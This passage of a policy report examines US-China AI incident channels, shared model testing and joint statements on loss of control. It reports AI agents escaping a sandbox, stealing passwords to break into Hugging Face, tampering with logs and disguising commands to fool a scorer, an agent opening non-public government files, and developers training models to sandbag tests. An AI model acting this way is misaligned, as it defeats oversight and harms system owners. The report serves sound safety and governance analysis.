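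Both arguments are sound for the cases they address. Most of the incidents of 2026 involved companies' websites and took days or weeks to understand. A civilian line is better for those incidents because it is more likely to stay open. In Jiang's case, a civilian line would be useless unless the civilian on duty could reach a military command centre within a minute or two. Giving each office the centre's internal telephone number would be easier than building a second hotline, but it would not help much if the exchange between two automated systems really is over in seconds.

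### What should trigger a message?

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system breaks down, acts unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, and which endangers people or property enough to call for "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* offers a rival design with numerical thresholds. Governments would report an incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously breaches critical infrastructure or disrupts it for more than an hour. Numerical thresholds are easier for officials to apply, but these seem badly set. A routine software failure at a large bank could cost more than $200,000 within hours.

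Both definitions are based on damage. A government worried about escalation should care more about how the other government sees an event, and the difference is clear when the definitions are applied to actual events.

| Event in 2026 | Karson and Koh's definition | The numerical thresholds | Could a rival government mistake it for an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Arguable; property was at risk, but perhaps not on a large scale | Only if losses were high enough or the platform counts as critical infrastructure | Yes, if the victim were in its country |
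| An OpenAI agent opens non-public Australian government files | Probably not | Probably not | Yes; it looks like spying |
| A faulty router halts US air traffic | No, since AI played no part | No, for the same reason | Yes, until somebody finds the router |
| A Chinese-developed model tries to contact a server in China during a test | No | No | Perhaps |

The Australian case is the most awkward. An agent that reads a foreign government's files may injure nobody and break nothing, so it falls outside both definitions, yet few events would do more to persuade Beijing that it was under attack. It fits Karson and Koh's broader list of shared risks, which includes unintended effects across borders. Their definition would work better if it also required a government to send a notice whenever an AI system run from its territory had entered or disrupted a system in the other country without an official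 order. After the New York talks in September, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that one use of the hotline would be similar, to report when an autonomous system had done something the other side could misread as an attack. Another was to warn of rogue AI detected anywhere in the world.

The air-traffic halt happened in November, within days of outages at Microsoft and a large bank. The homeland security secretary soon blamed ageing computer systems, and the transportation secretary told the Senate on 2 December that a misconfigured router had caused the halt, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. An incident channel would have been somewhat useful even though no AI was involved, because American officials could have asked Beijing whether it knew anything, or told it that they did not suspect an attack.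 A channel that accepts only confirmed AI incidents would exclude such messages when they would be useful.

The last case in the table comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that two senators cited it in a letter to the White House. The model was Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops and mostly releases for anyone to download. If a Canadian firm runs the model on its own computers, Alibaba may have no record of the attempt, so Beijing might not know about it. The two governments would have to agree whether the developer's country or the operator's country sends the notice. The operator's country makes more sense, since it can see the computers involved.

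Disputes over definitions will continue whatever the agreement says. They should do less harm in a voluntary channel than in a treaty, because a voluntary channel has no binding reporting rules to break. Officials would mainly use the definition to decide when to alert someone urgently. There would still be trouble if one government later discovered that the other had known about an incident and stayed silent, and a clear list of examples would make that silence harder to explain.

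A channel of this kind also requires less of the two governments than some experts want, because an official can send a notice about an intrusion before the governments agree on which intrusions are forbidden. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism in which they would define red lines on cyber operations, model theft and other matters. A Brookings article replies that this is more than anyone can reasonably expect in the next phase.

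### What would the message contain?

Under the numerical proposal, the sender would provide a short summary with a model card (a brief description of the model and its known limits), the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its impact, and what the sender will do next. Karson and Koh suggest building a common template from existing work, including the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The European Union already asks for more from companies that have signed its AI code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, their reports must include a timeline, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

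Much of that would be unwise between rivals, at least in a first message, because a full account of a failure is also a guide to repeating it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment by exploiting a flaw in an internal software service. If Washington had described the flaw to Beijing before OpenAI repaired it, it would have been handing a Chinese intelligence officer a way into an American AI company. But the victim does not need to know how the agents escaped. It needs to know what they did to its own systems. A first message could therefore be limited to:

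1. when the activity began, and whether it has stopped;
2. which outside systems the AI reached, and through which accounts or addresses;
3. what it copied, changed or deleted, so far as anyone knows;
4. whether any official or company employee ordered it;
5. how sure the sender is of each answer, and when the next message will come.

This reveals little about the model's design. It does confirm that an American model can carry out such an intrusion, but the victim usually knows that already. The explanation of the flaw could follow once the company has fixed it.

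American officials would send most of the notices at first, because the best-known intrusions of 2026 came from American laboratories. Karson and Koh think China is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if both sides see roughly equal risk, and they point to growing concern in Beijing about AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, lists incident reporting under reciprocity, one of her principles for cooperation, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. American officials may still ask what they are getting in return if two years go by without a Chinese notice, but their own notices would protect the United States from retaliation for incidents it did not order.

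#### A false message

In an article about military hotlines, The Washington Times (2020) reported that military and intelligence officials have long worried that China could use a crisis line for "attack or deception". A channel for AI incidents could be misused in the same way. For example, a government could hack a power company in the other country, blame a runaway AI agent, and ask for patience while it shuts the agent down. The defenders might then hesitate for several hours, giving the hackers the time they wanted.

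The receiver can guard against false notices by treating each one as an unverified claim. It should keep expelling the intruder at full speed, which is the right response to either an accident or an attack, and delay only retaliation. It can also ask for something observable, such as the activity stopping at a stated minute. If the activity stops, the sender evidently controls the source, although this does not prove that the intrusion was an accident. If a government were caught lying in a notice, its later notices would be worthless, so it would save the lie for an occasion important enough to justify losing that credibility, such as the start of a war. The channel is therefore least trustworthy when the stakes are highest, and neither IAPS design can change that.

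### How fast, and what happens next

The numerical proposal gives governments 48 hours to report an incident, the same length as the notice period that makes the Defense Telephone Link seem too slow. The 48 hours start when the incident happens, so the deadline could pass before anyone notices it. Under the European code, companies have between two and 15 days to report, depending on severity, then must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Those periods suit a regulator who wants an accurate account, but would be far too long for a government deciding whether to treat an intrusion as an act of war.

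The two sides could send a brief alert within an hour of discovering an incident and follow with a fuller message within a day or two. The alert might contain only a warning that an AI system in one country may have entered a named system in the other. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes Jiang's proposed hotline as a way to clarify whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" may be the most useful of the three, because it is the only one a careful official can usually give in the first hour.

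The alert has to be read by someone who can tell a serious intrusion from a harmless one and knows which company or ministry to call. Translation also takes time, though fixed fields in the alert help with that. The receiver can reasonably ask whether other copies of the agent are still running, where any stolen data has gone, and which passwords it should cancel. It should not expect answers about how the developer trained the model. The sender should not ask how the victim detected the intrusion, because the answer would help the next intruder. Either side may decline to answer in a voluntary channel, so these limits depend more on habit than on rules.

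Officials would get into the habit of using the channel by practising. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges to keep it "operationally warm", while Chen would reserve a hotline for true emergencies so that it does not become another place for ordinary complaints. The two proposals are compatible if routine traffic consists of test messages and technical updates, and a separate code marks an emergency. If Beijing stopped answering the monthly test, Washington would also find out before an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that companies respond to incidents much better when they have prepared in advance and named the people responsible.

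Under AIRID's fourth function, officials would meet after the incident to review what happened. The numerical proposal would give the review to a group of developers from both countries. They would have the necessary expertise, but American companies, and especially their lawyers, would be reluctant to reveal the companies' failures to Chinese competitors. A review by officials, with companies present when their own model is discussed, seems easier to arrange.

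### Hugging Face, had it been Chinese

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, a commentary that draws on OpenAI's account, describes how the agents found a way to talk to each other, reached the public internet, collected Hugging Face users' exposed passwords, and used them to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety research groups, estimated that about 700 agents took part.

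Suppose the victim had been a Chinese platform of the same kind, and that the incident channel had been open.

| Date | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break in | Nothing from Washington, because OpenAI had not noticed; a query from Beijing, if the company saw the intrusion and told its government |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | A query from Beijing with times, addresses and the accounts used |
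| 19 July | OpenAI detects the activity | An alert, marked as under investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | A notice that an American company's test had gone wrong, with its containment status |
| Late August | METR, Redwood and OpenAI publish reports | Evidence for a joint review |

A channel would probably have helped here. If Beijing had sent a query on 16 July, American officials could have passed the addresses and times to the few companies that run agents on this scale, and OpenAI might have searched its records three days sooner. But Karson and Koh would keep questions of attribution out of the channel, and asking who is behind an intrusion comes very close to one. The two sides would have to relax that limit for this to work. Officials could ask more narrowly whether any company in the other country was running agents from these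 addresses.

The notice of 20 July would have been hard to believe. It would have told Beijing that hundreds of AI agents had organised themselves and attacked a Chinese company without orders, and that the agents belonged to a company that also works for the US military. This would have been true, but a hacking unit could have told the same story to excuse a deliberate attack. The notice would have been more credible with details that the victim could check against its own records, such as which stolen accounts the agents had used and in what order.

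Even then the first account might have contained mistakes. The investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs and had disguised their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the investigators, but an engineer who relied on the same logs on 20 July could have misled Washington, which would then have misled Beijing. An outside investigation finished more than five weeks later would have been much better evidence and could have corrected the record, if Beijing had not already retaliated.

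### The Australian files

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government data portal. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI's agents also got into several American government sites, and Veja mentions similar accounts from other laboratories.

If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry that did not notice they were being read, the channel would have gone unused until September. Washington would then have had to decide, two weeks before Xi's visit, whether to tell Beijing that an American program had been reading the files since June. Many officials would have wanted to wait until Xi had gone home, and a voluntary channel would have allowed them to.

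If the ministry did notice, asking about the intrusion through the channel could have made the quarrel worse than not asking. Chinese officials might have traced the intrusion to American computers in late June and asked Washington about it. Washington would have checked with its intelligence agencies, found nothing, and replied in good faith that the United States was not responsible. When it retracted that answer in September, Beijing would have had good reason to think the Americans had lied.

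Al-Sayed's criticism is strongest here. She argues that state-to-state notices are pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable, because governments can't report incidents they don't know about. In the Hugging Face case, a channel could have helped without new rules, since the victim announced the attack and OpenAI found the cause within days. In the case of the Australian files, it could have done almost nothing for 12 weeks. Karson and Koh accept that both countries have weak systems for learning of incidents at home. They would still start setting up a channel, because that takes time and good domestic reporting might take too long to develop.

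They are probably right to start, provided that officials are careful about denials. A government whose companies have no duty to report incidents to it should not deny that its country was responsible. It can say that it has asked the main developers, which ones have replied, and that it has found nothing so far.

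## What could American and Chinese model testers share?

Testers try to find an AI model's dangerous abilities early, preferably before a company releases it, whereas officials would use an incident channel only after a system had done something alarming. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing practices. Much of what they could exchange is already public, but a few parts of an evaluation would show a rival how to improve its models, help a developer cheat on the tests, or give instructions to criminals.

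### How testers build an evaluation

CAISI, the American testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a typical example on 23 July 2026. They had tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Such a test starts from a threat model, which describes who might use the AI to do harm and what holds them back now. For hacking, it might describe a small criminal group that has got into a company's network but lacks the skill to go further. The testers then need tasks that resemble the harm without causing it. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

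The testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model can fail a test because it had poor instructions, no tools or too little time, and a more patient criminal might still succeed with it. So testers give the model tools, let it run as an agent and repeat the test. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They also switched off safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison, because refusals would have hidden what those models can do.

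The testers scored each model by how far it got through the steps of the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so that success shows little more than that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems. Many evaluations also set a threshold, a result at which someone has to act, perhaps by delaying a release. The Kimi K3 assessment sets no threshold and only compares models.

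| Part of the evaluation | Usually safe to share | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Types of attacker and harm, and why attackers mostly fail today | Which of a country's own networks or laboratories are weakest |
| Tasks | Public tests; the kind of task and how long a human needs | Unpublished questions, which a developer could train on; laboratory recipes |
| Elicitation | Common agent software, token limits, number of attempts | New techniques that raise a model's performance |
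| Scoring | Scoring rules, averages, margins of error | Full records of successful attacks |
| Threshold | The general level of ability that would cause concern | The exact pass mark on a private test |

Elicitation causes the most trouble between rivals, because a technique that reveals how dangerous a model could become usually makes it more useful too.

### Bucknall and colleagues on what rivals can share

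*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of this problem. It covers four areas of technical work and four ways cooperation could go wrong. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

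| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about a model or data centre) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written procedures and best practices) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared software or computers) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
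| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocol writing than on infrastructure or evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the last two. Their best example of the danger of sharing testing methods is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from a language model and which some developers now build into their products. If one government had found it first and shared it as a testing tip, it would have improved its rival's models.

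Sharing tests can also reveal sensitive knowledge. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need specialists who know where amateurs go wrong, and a good set of questions reveals some of what those specialists know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers, or with the reliability of testing itself. For example, testers everywhere need to know whether a model did well because the questions were in its training data.

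The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so it mostly reflects Western researchers' concerns. It gives evaluations a single rating, though they range from exchanging a list of questions to letting a rival's staff use one's model. If rated separately, a shared reporting format would count as a protocol, and protocols got the lowest rating in every column.

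No later study seems to have tested these ratings. A July 2026 Brookings article by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander comes closest to disputing them. They would make testing protocols and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) a key part of the official talks. Their first list of risks includes cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the most sensitive subjects. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to describe its own methods and would keep access to American models off the agenda. But a conversation about testing for weapons knowledge would probably get vague quite quickly.

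### What each side already tests

#### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models without needing anyone's cooperation, because their developers release the weights. CAISI (2026) published its most thorough recent evaluation on 1 May, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), and combined the results with a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

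p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is ability, δ is difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task solves it half the time. On the resulting scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier.

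DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI thought the scores DeepSeek had chosen to report implied a gap of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, DeepSeek V4 got 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not released, they got 44 and 78. We can't tell from the scores alone whether DeepSeek's model saw public questions in training or the public exam is too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

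CAISI took some care to be fair. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, ran the model on DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that its test setup worked. But no Chinese laboratory can repeat the PortBench test, so DeepSeek has to take that result on trust.

Chinese scholars object more to Americans setting the terms alone than to testing itself. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports a mutual exchange of evaluation and red-teaming methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who like Cai does not speak for the government, also wants technical exchanges on evaluation.

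A Chinese developer might understandably be wary of volunteering test results without knowing what Washington might do with them. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof of American dominance. CAISI has also measured political censorship, and found a Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), though the article does not connect the order to CAISI's tests.

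#### Chinese tests

Among Chinese testers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, does the work most like CAISI's. In 2025 it tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk, and reported that no model had crossed a red line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's methods are converging with American and British ones. The same paper describes Chinese companies as further behind, having acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but not adopted them systematically.

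Chinese interest in comparing methods has continued. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists coordinated safety evaluations first among five tasks for international cooperation. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report, and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei contributed, though it does not represent any company's or government's position.

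#### Joint tests, without China

Government institutes have tested models together, but only in a group that excludes China. The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. The network followed it with an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and one on agents in July 2025, which the United States did not join. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, and the paper found no published exercise after that.

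So the US would be offering China a kind of cooperation that it has partly dropped with its allies, though CAISI and UK AISI still tested Kimi K3 together a year later.

### Steps of exchange, from easiest to hardest

**Published methods.** The simplest step is for each side to publish how it tests and read what the other publishes. This should need no agreement, but the United States has made it harder. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Kimi K3 assessment came out six weeks later, so the order either had exceptions or did not take effect immediately. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*,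 and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). American officials could still share methods privately, but Chinese testers would learn more from the detailed public reports that CAISI was issuing in the spring.

**Shared vocabulary and reporting formats.** Testers could agree on what a report must include. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, a laboratory that makes only three attempts has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of seeing no success, and might report that the model cannot do it. After ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. A common format would list the exact version of the model, the agent software, the token limit, the number of attempts, the language, and whether safeguards were on, none of which is secret.

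The testers would argue more about vocabulary than format. Beijing's idea of AI safety includes keeping politically sensitive content out of a model's answers, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, while CAISI includes censorship in its findings about Chinese models. The testers could leave out political content and define terms only for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes looking for a way to classify and rank risks that would be acceptable to a wider range of countries. This would also answer Cai's complaint about American definitions.

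American and Chinese testers could run parallel tests, in which each side tests the same open-weight model on its own computers and the two compare results. Neither side would have to give the other any access, because anyone can already download the model. American and British testers began similarly, planning at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

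In **joint exercises**, the testers would design the tasks together and perhaps share software or servers. Weeks of contact would build working relationships but also give intelligence services more opportunities to gather information. With free testing software such as Inspect, which UK AISI developed and CAISI used on DeepSeek V4, the testers would have less to build together. Testing models in different languages might be a good first subject. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is especially useful there, and Chinese testers know more than American ones about how people phrase requests in Chinese.

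**Access to unreleased models** is very unlikely within two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that found previously unknown flaws in software, according to Brookings. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and its safer version, Fable, but later lifted the restriction on Fable. The Chinese side would have trouble reciprocating. Many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, used only each other's public models in a joint evaluation in 2025.

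### A parallel test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 would be a good model for a first parallel test. CAISI and UK AISI have already published results for it. It also isn't a DeepSeek product, so CAISI would not need to find out whether the October order exempts testers. The two sides could add an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, for balance.

The testers could use ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model must turn the flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for stages along the way. In July Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

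Suppose CAISI ran one half of the test and the Shanghai AI Laboratory the other.

1. They agree on the model file, the agent software, the token limit and the number of attempts. Each confirms that it has the same file by comparing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Each runs a common version of the test with exactly those settings.
3. Each runs its own version as well, using whatever private elicitation techniques it likes.
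4. They swap fingerprints of their result files before they swap the files, so that neither can adjust its numbers after seeing the other's.
5. For the common version, they disclose the score on each task, the tokens used and any refusals. For their own versions, they disclose only the total. Neither hands over a working attack.

If the common scores came out at, say, 32 and 15 per cent, one laboratory would probably have a fault in its set-up, and the task-by-task scores would help find it. A gap of only a few points would mean little with 41 tasks. Set-up problems happen easily. In July, before the weights were due for release, Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited CAISI and UK AISI to a selection of tests.

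The private versions would be more interesting. Suppose CAISI got 35 per cent and Shanghai got 55. The Americans would learn that they had underestimated this model, and perhaps others, including American ones. They would know roughly how much ability they had missed, but not how Shanghai found it. Shanghai would have revealed that it is better at finding what a model can do, which its government might regret. Either side might therefore hold back its best techniques, so each would have to treat the other's private score as a minimum.

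The laboratories could also test safeguards by making the same harmful requests in English and Chinese and recording only how often the model refuses. The censorship results for Kimi K2 Thinking concern politics, but they suggest that a model can behave quite differently in different languages. An American tester who works only in English might miss a weakness that a Chinese-speaking criminal could find.

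### Would sharing help a rival, or help developers cheat?

Because the United States leads in AI, critics can argue that any exchange of testing methods mostly benefits China. Developers can also use a good test as a target. A laboratory trying to build a hacking model, for example, could use one to measure its progress precisely, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge.

This is a good reason not to share private tasks and new elicitation techniques, but a weak reason to withhold reporting formats or results on public benchmarks, which Chinese laboratories can already run. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Advice on how many attempts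 to run is also simple enough to share without revealing anything sensitive.

Both sides would learn from the exchange. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it could also lead Chinese security officials to keep their best testers at home.

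Cheating is harder to deal with. A developer that wants to look impressive can train its model on the test questions to raise its score. One that fears a delay to its release could train its model to answer wrongly or refuse when a question resembles the test, to lower its score. Both would be easier if the two governments had circulated the questions. Published questions also tend to end up in training data even when no one intends to cheat.

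Testers can keep their questions private and replace them regularly, sharing only a description of what they cover. But then nobody else can check the result, as DeepSeek cannot with PortBench. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with sealed computing environments that keep the test questions private while an evaluation runs. If that worked between rivals, CAISI could run PortBench on an unreleased Chinese model without showing Moonshot or DeepSeek the questions. Both sides would first have to trust the hardware, and the most advanced chips suited to this are American designs subject to US restrictions on sales to China.

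## Would the two governments jointly acknowledge that AI could escape human control?

The two governments could issue a joint statement on loss of control without revealing any secrets, including the methods that testers have to protect. They would only have to agree on a sentence or two, and Chinese documents and speeches already contain most of what the statement would need. The Trump administration takes AI risks more seriously than it did in 2025, but it worries mainly about hackers and Chinese models, so its agreement would probably be harder to get than China's.

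### Three versions of the statement

A joint statement could acknowledge only that the risk exists, could also call it shared and serious, or could go further and commit each government to precautions. The wording of these options is invented.

| Version | Possible wording | What it would unlock at home | What it would unlock between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare acknowledgement | "Advanced AI systems could act outside human control." | Officials can work on the problem without first having to argue that it is real | The AI dialogue can put loss of control on its agenda by name |
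| Shared and serious risk | "This would endanger both countries, and neither can deal with it alone." | Ministries can ask for staff and money | Each side has a reason to ask about the other's runaway systems, and to warn it about its own |
| Named precautions | "Each government will see that developers contain and monitor AI agents during tests." | Legislators and journalists can ask whether it has happened | Each side can ask the other for progress reports |

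Jointly acknowledging the risk could help most in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would find Washington's explanation a little easier to believe if both presidents had already said this could happen. Their acknowledgment would also make a false explanation easier to believe. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, hopes that talking about common risks will help the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He lists loss of control first among the technical risks.

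The governments may prefer a softer statement, that AI should always remain under human control. A president can endorse that goal without admitting that it might not be met. Xi already uses the phrase regularly. Trump could easily repeat it, and it would commit him to very little.

### What both countries signed in 2023

The United States and China have jointly acknowledged the risk once before, when they and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The declaration named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risk, and said that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development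 of superintelligence, quotes the declaration's call for international cooperation.

So the two governments have already accepted roughly the middle version, but in a long text that more than two dozen others also signed. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

### China's wording has become more specific

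In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press a stop button, according to MIRI. In 2024 a Chinese national standards committee, TC260, published the first version of its AI safety governance framework, a set of guidance for developers and users. The framework mentioned loss of human control as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

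The 2025 revision added a principle on preventing loss of control (China Daily, 2025) and treated the problem as something engineers could work on. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, it also called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Karson and Koh report that China's national emergency plan, the same year, listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing is evidence of concern about AI emergencies in general, since an "AI security incident" need not involve a system that escapes control.

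The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to speed up its own progress through "recursive" self-improvement, in which systems help to build better systems. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of self-improvement will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. That is very close to a bare acknowledgement, in a document that the government supervised.

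Xi has moved in the same direction. At a Politburo study session in January 2026, he mentioned loss of control over future technologies generally. In July, he told governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this his first known mention of the risk for AI in particular. The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), leaves out the sentence on loss of control but keeps a softer one about human control. Xi used the softer one again in Shenzhen in November, according to Global Times.

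Arcesati also warns that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Chinese leaders may not be worried about the same failures as Western safety researchers. Not all Chinese institutions treat the risk as urgent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by CAICT, a state research institute, gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, though it would be very severe.

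Chinese officials have been more specific about agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that get around their test environments and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. American and Chinese officials could discuss such cases without agreeing on a general definition of "control".

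### Washington has come round to some risks

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did acknowledge that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposed research on ways to understand and control AI systems. But it presented unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake.

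Karson and Koh credit Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos with a shift in the administration's approach, which led to an executive order on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. It has them decide which models it covers but does not otherwise specify what they should look for. A month later, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

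Trump himself sounded more cautious by November. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. His warning was milder than anything Xi said in July, and it is unclear whether by "bad elements" he meant people or machines.

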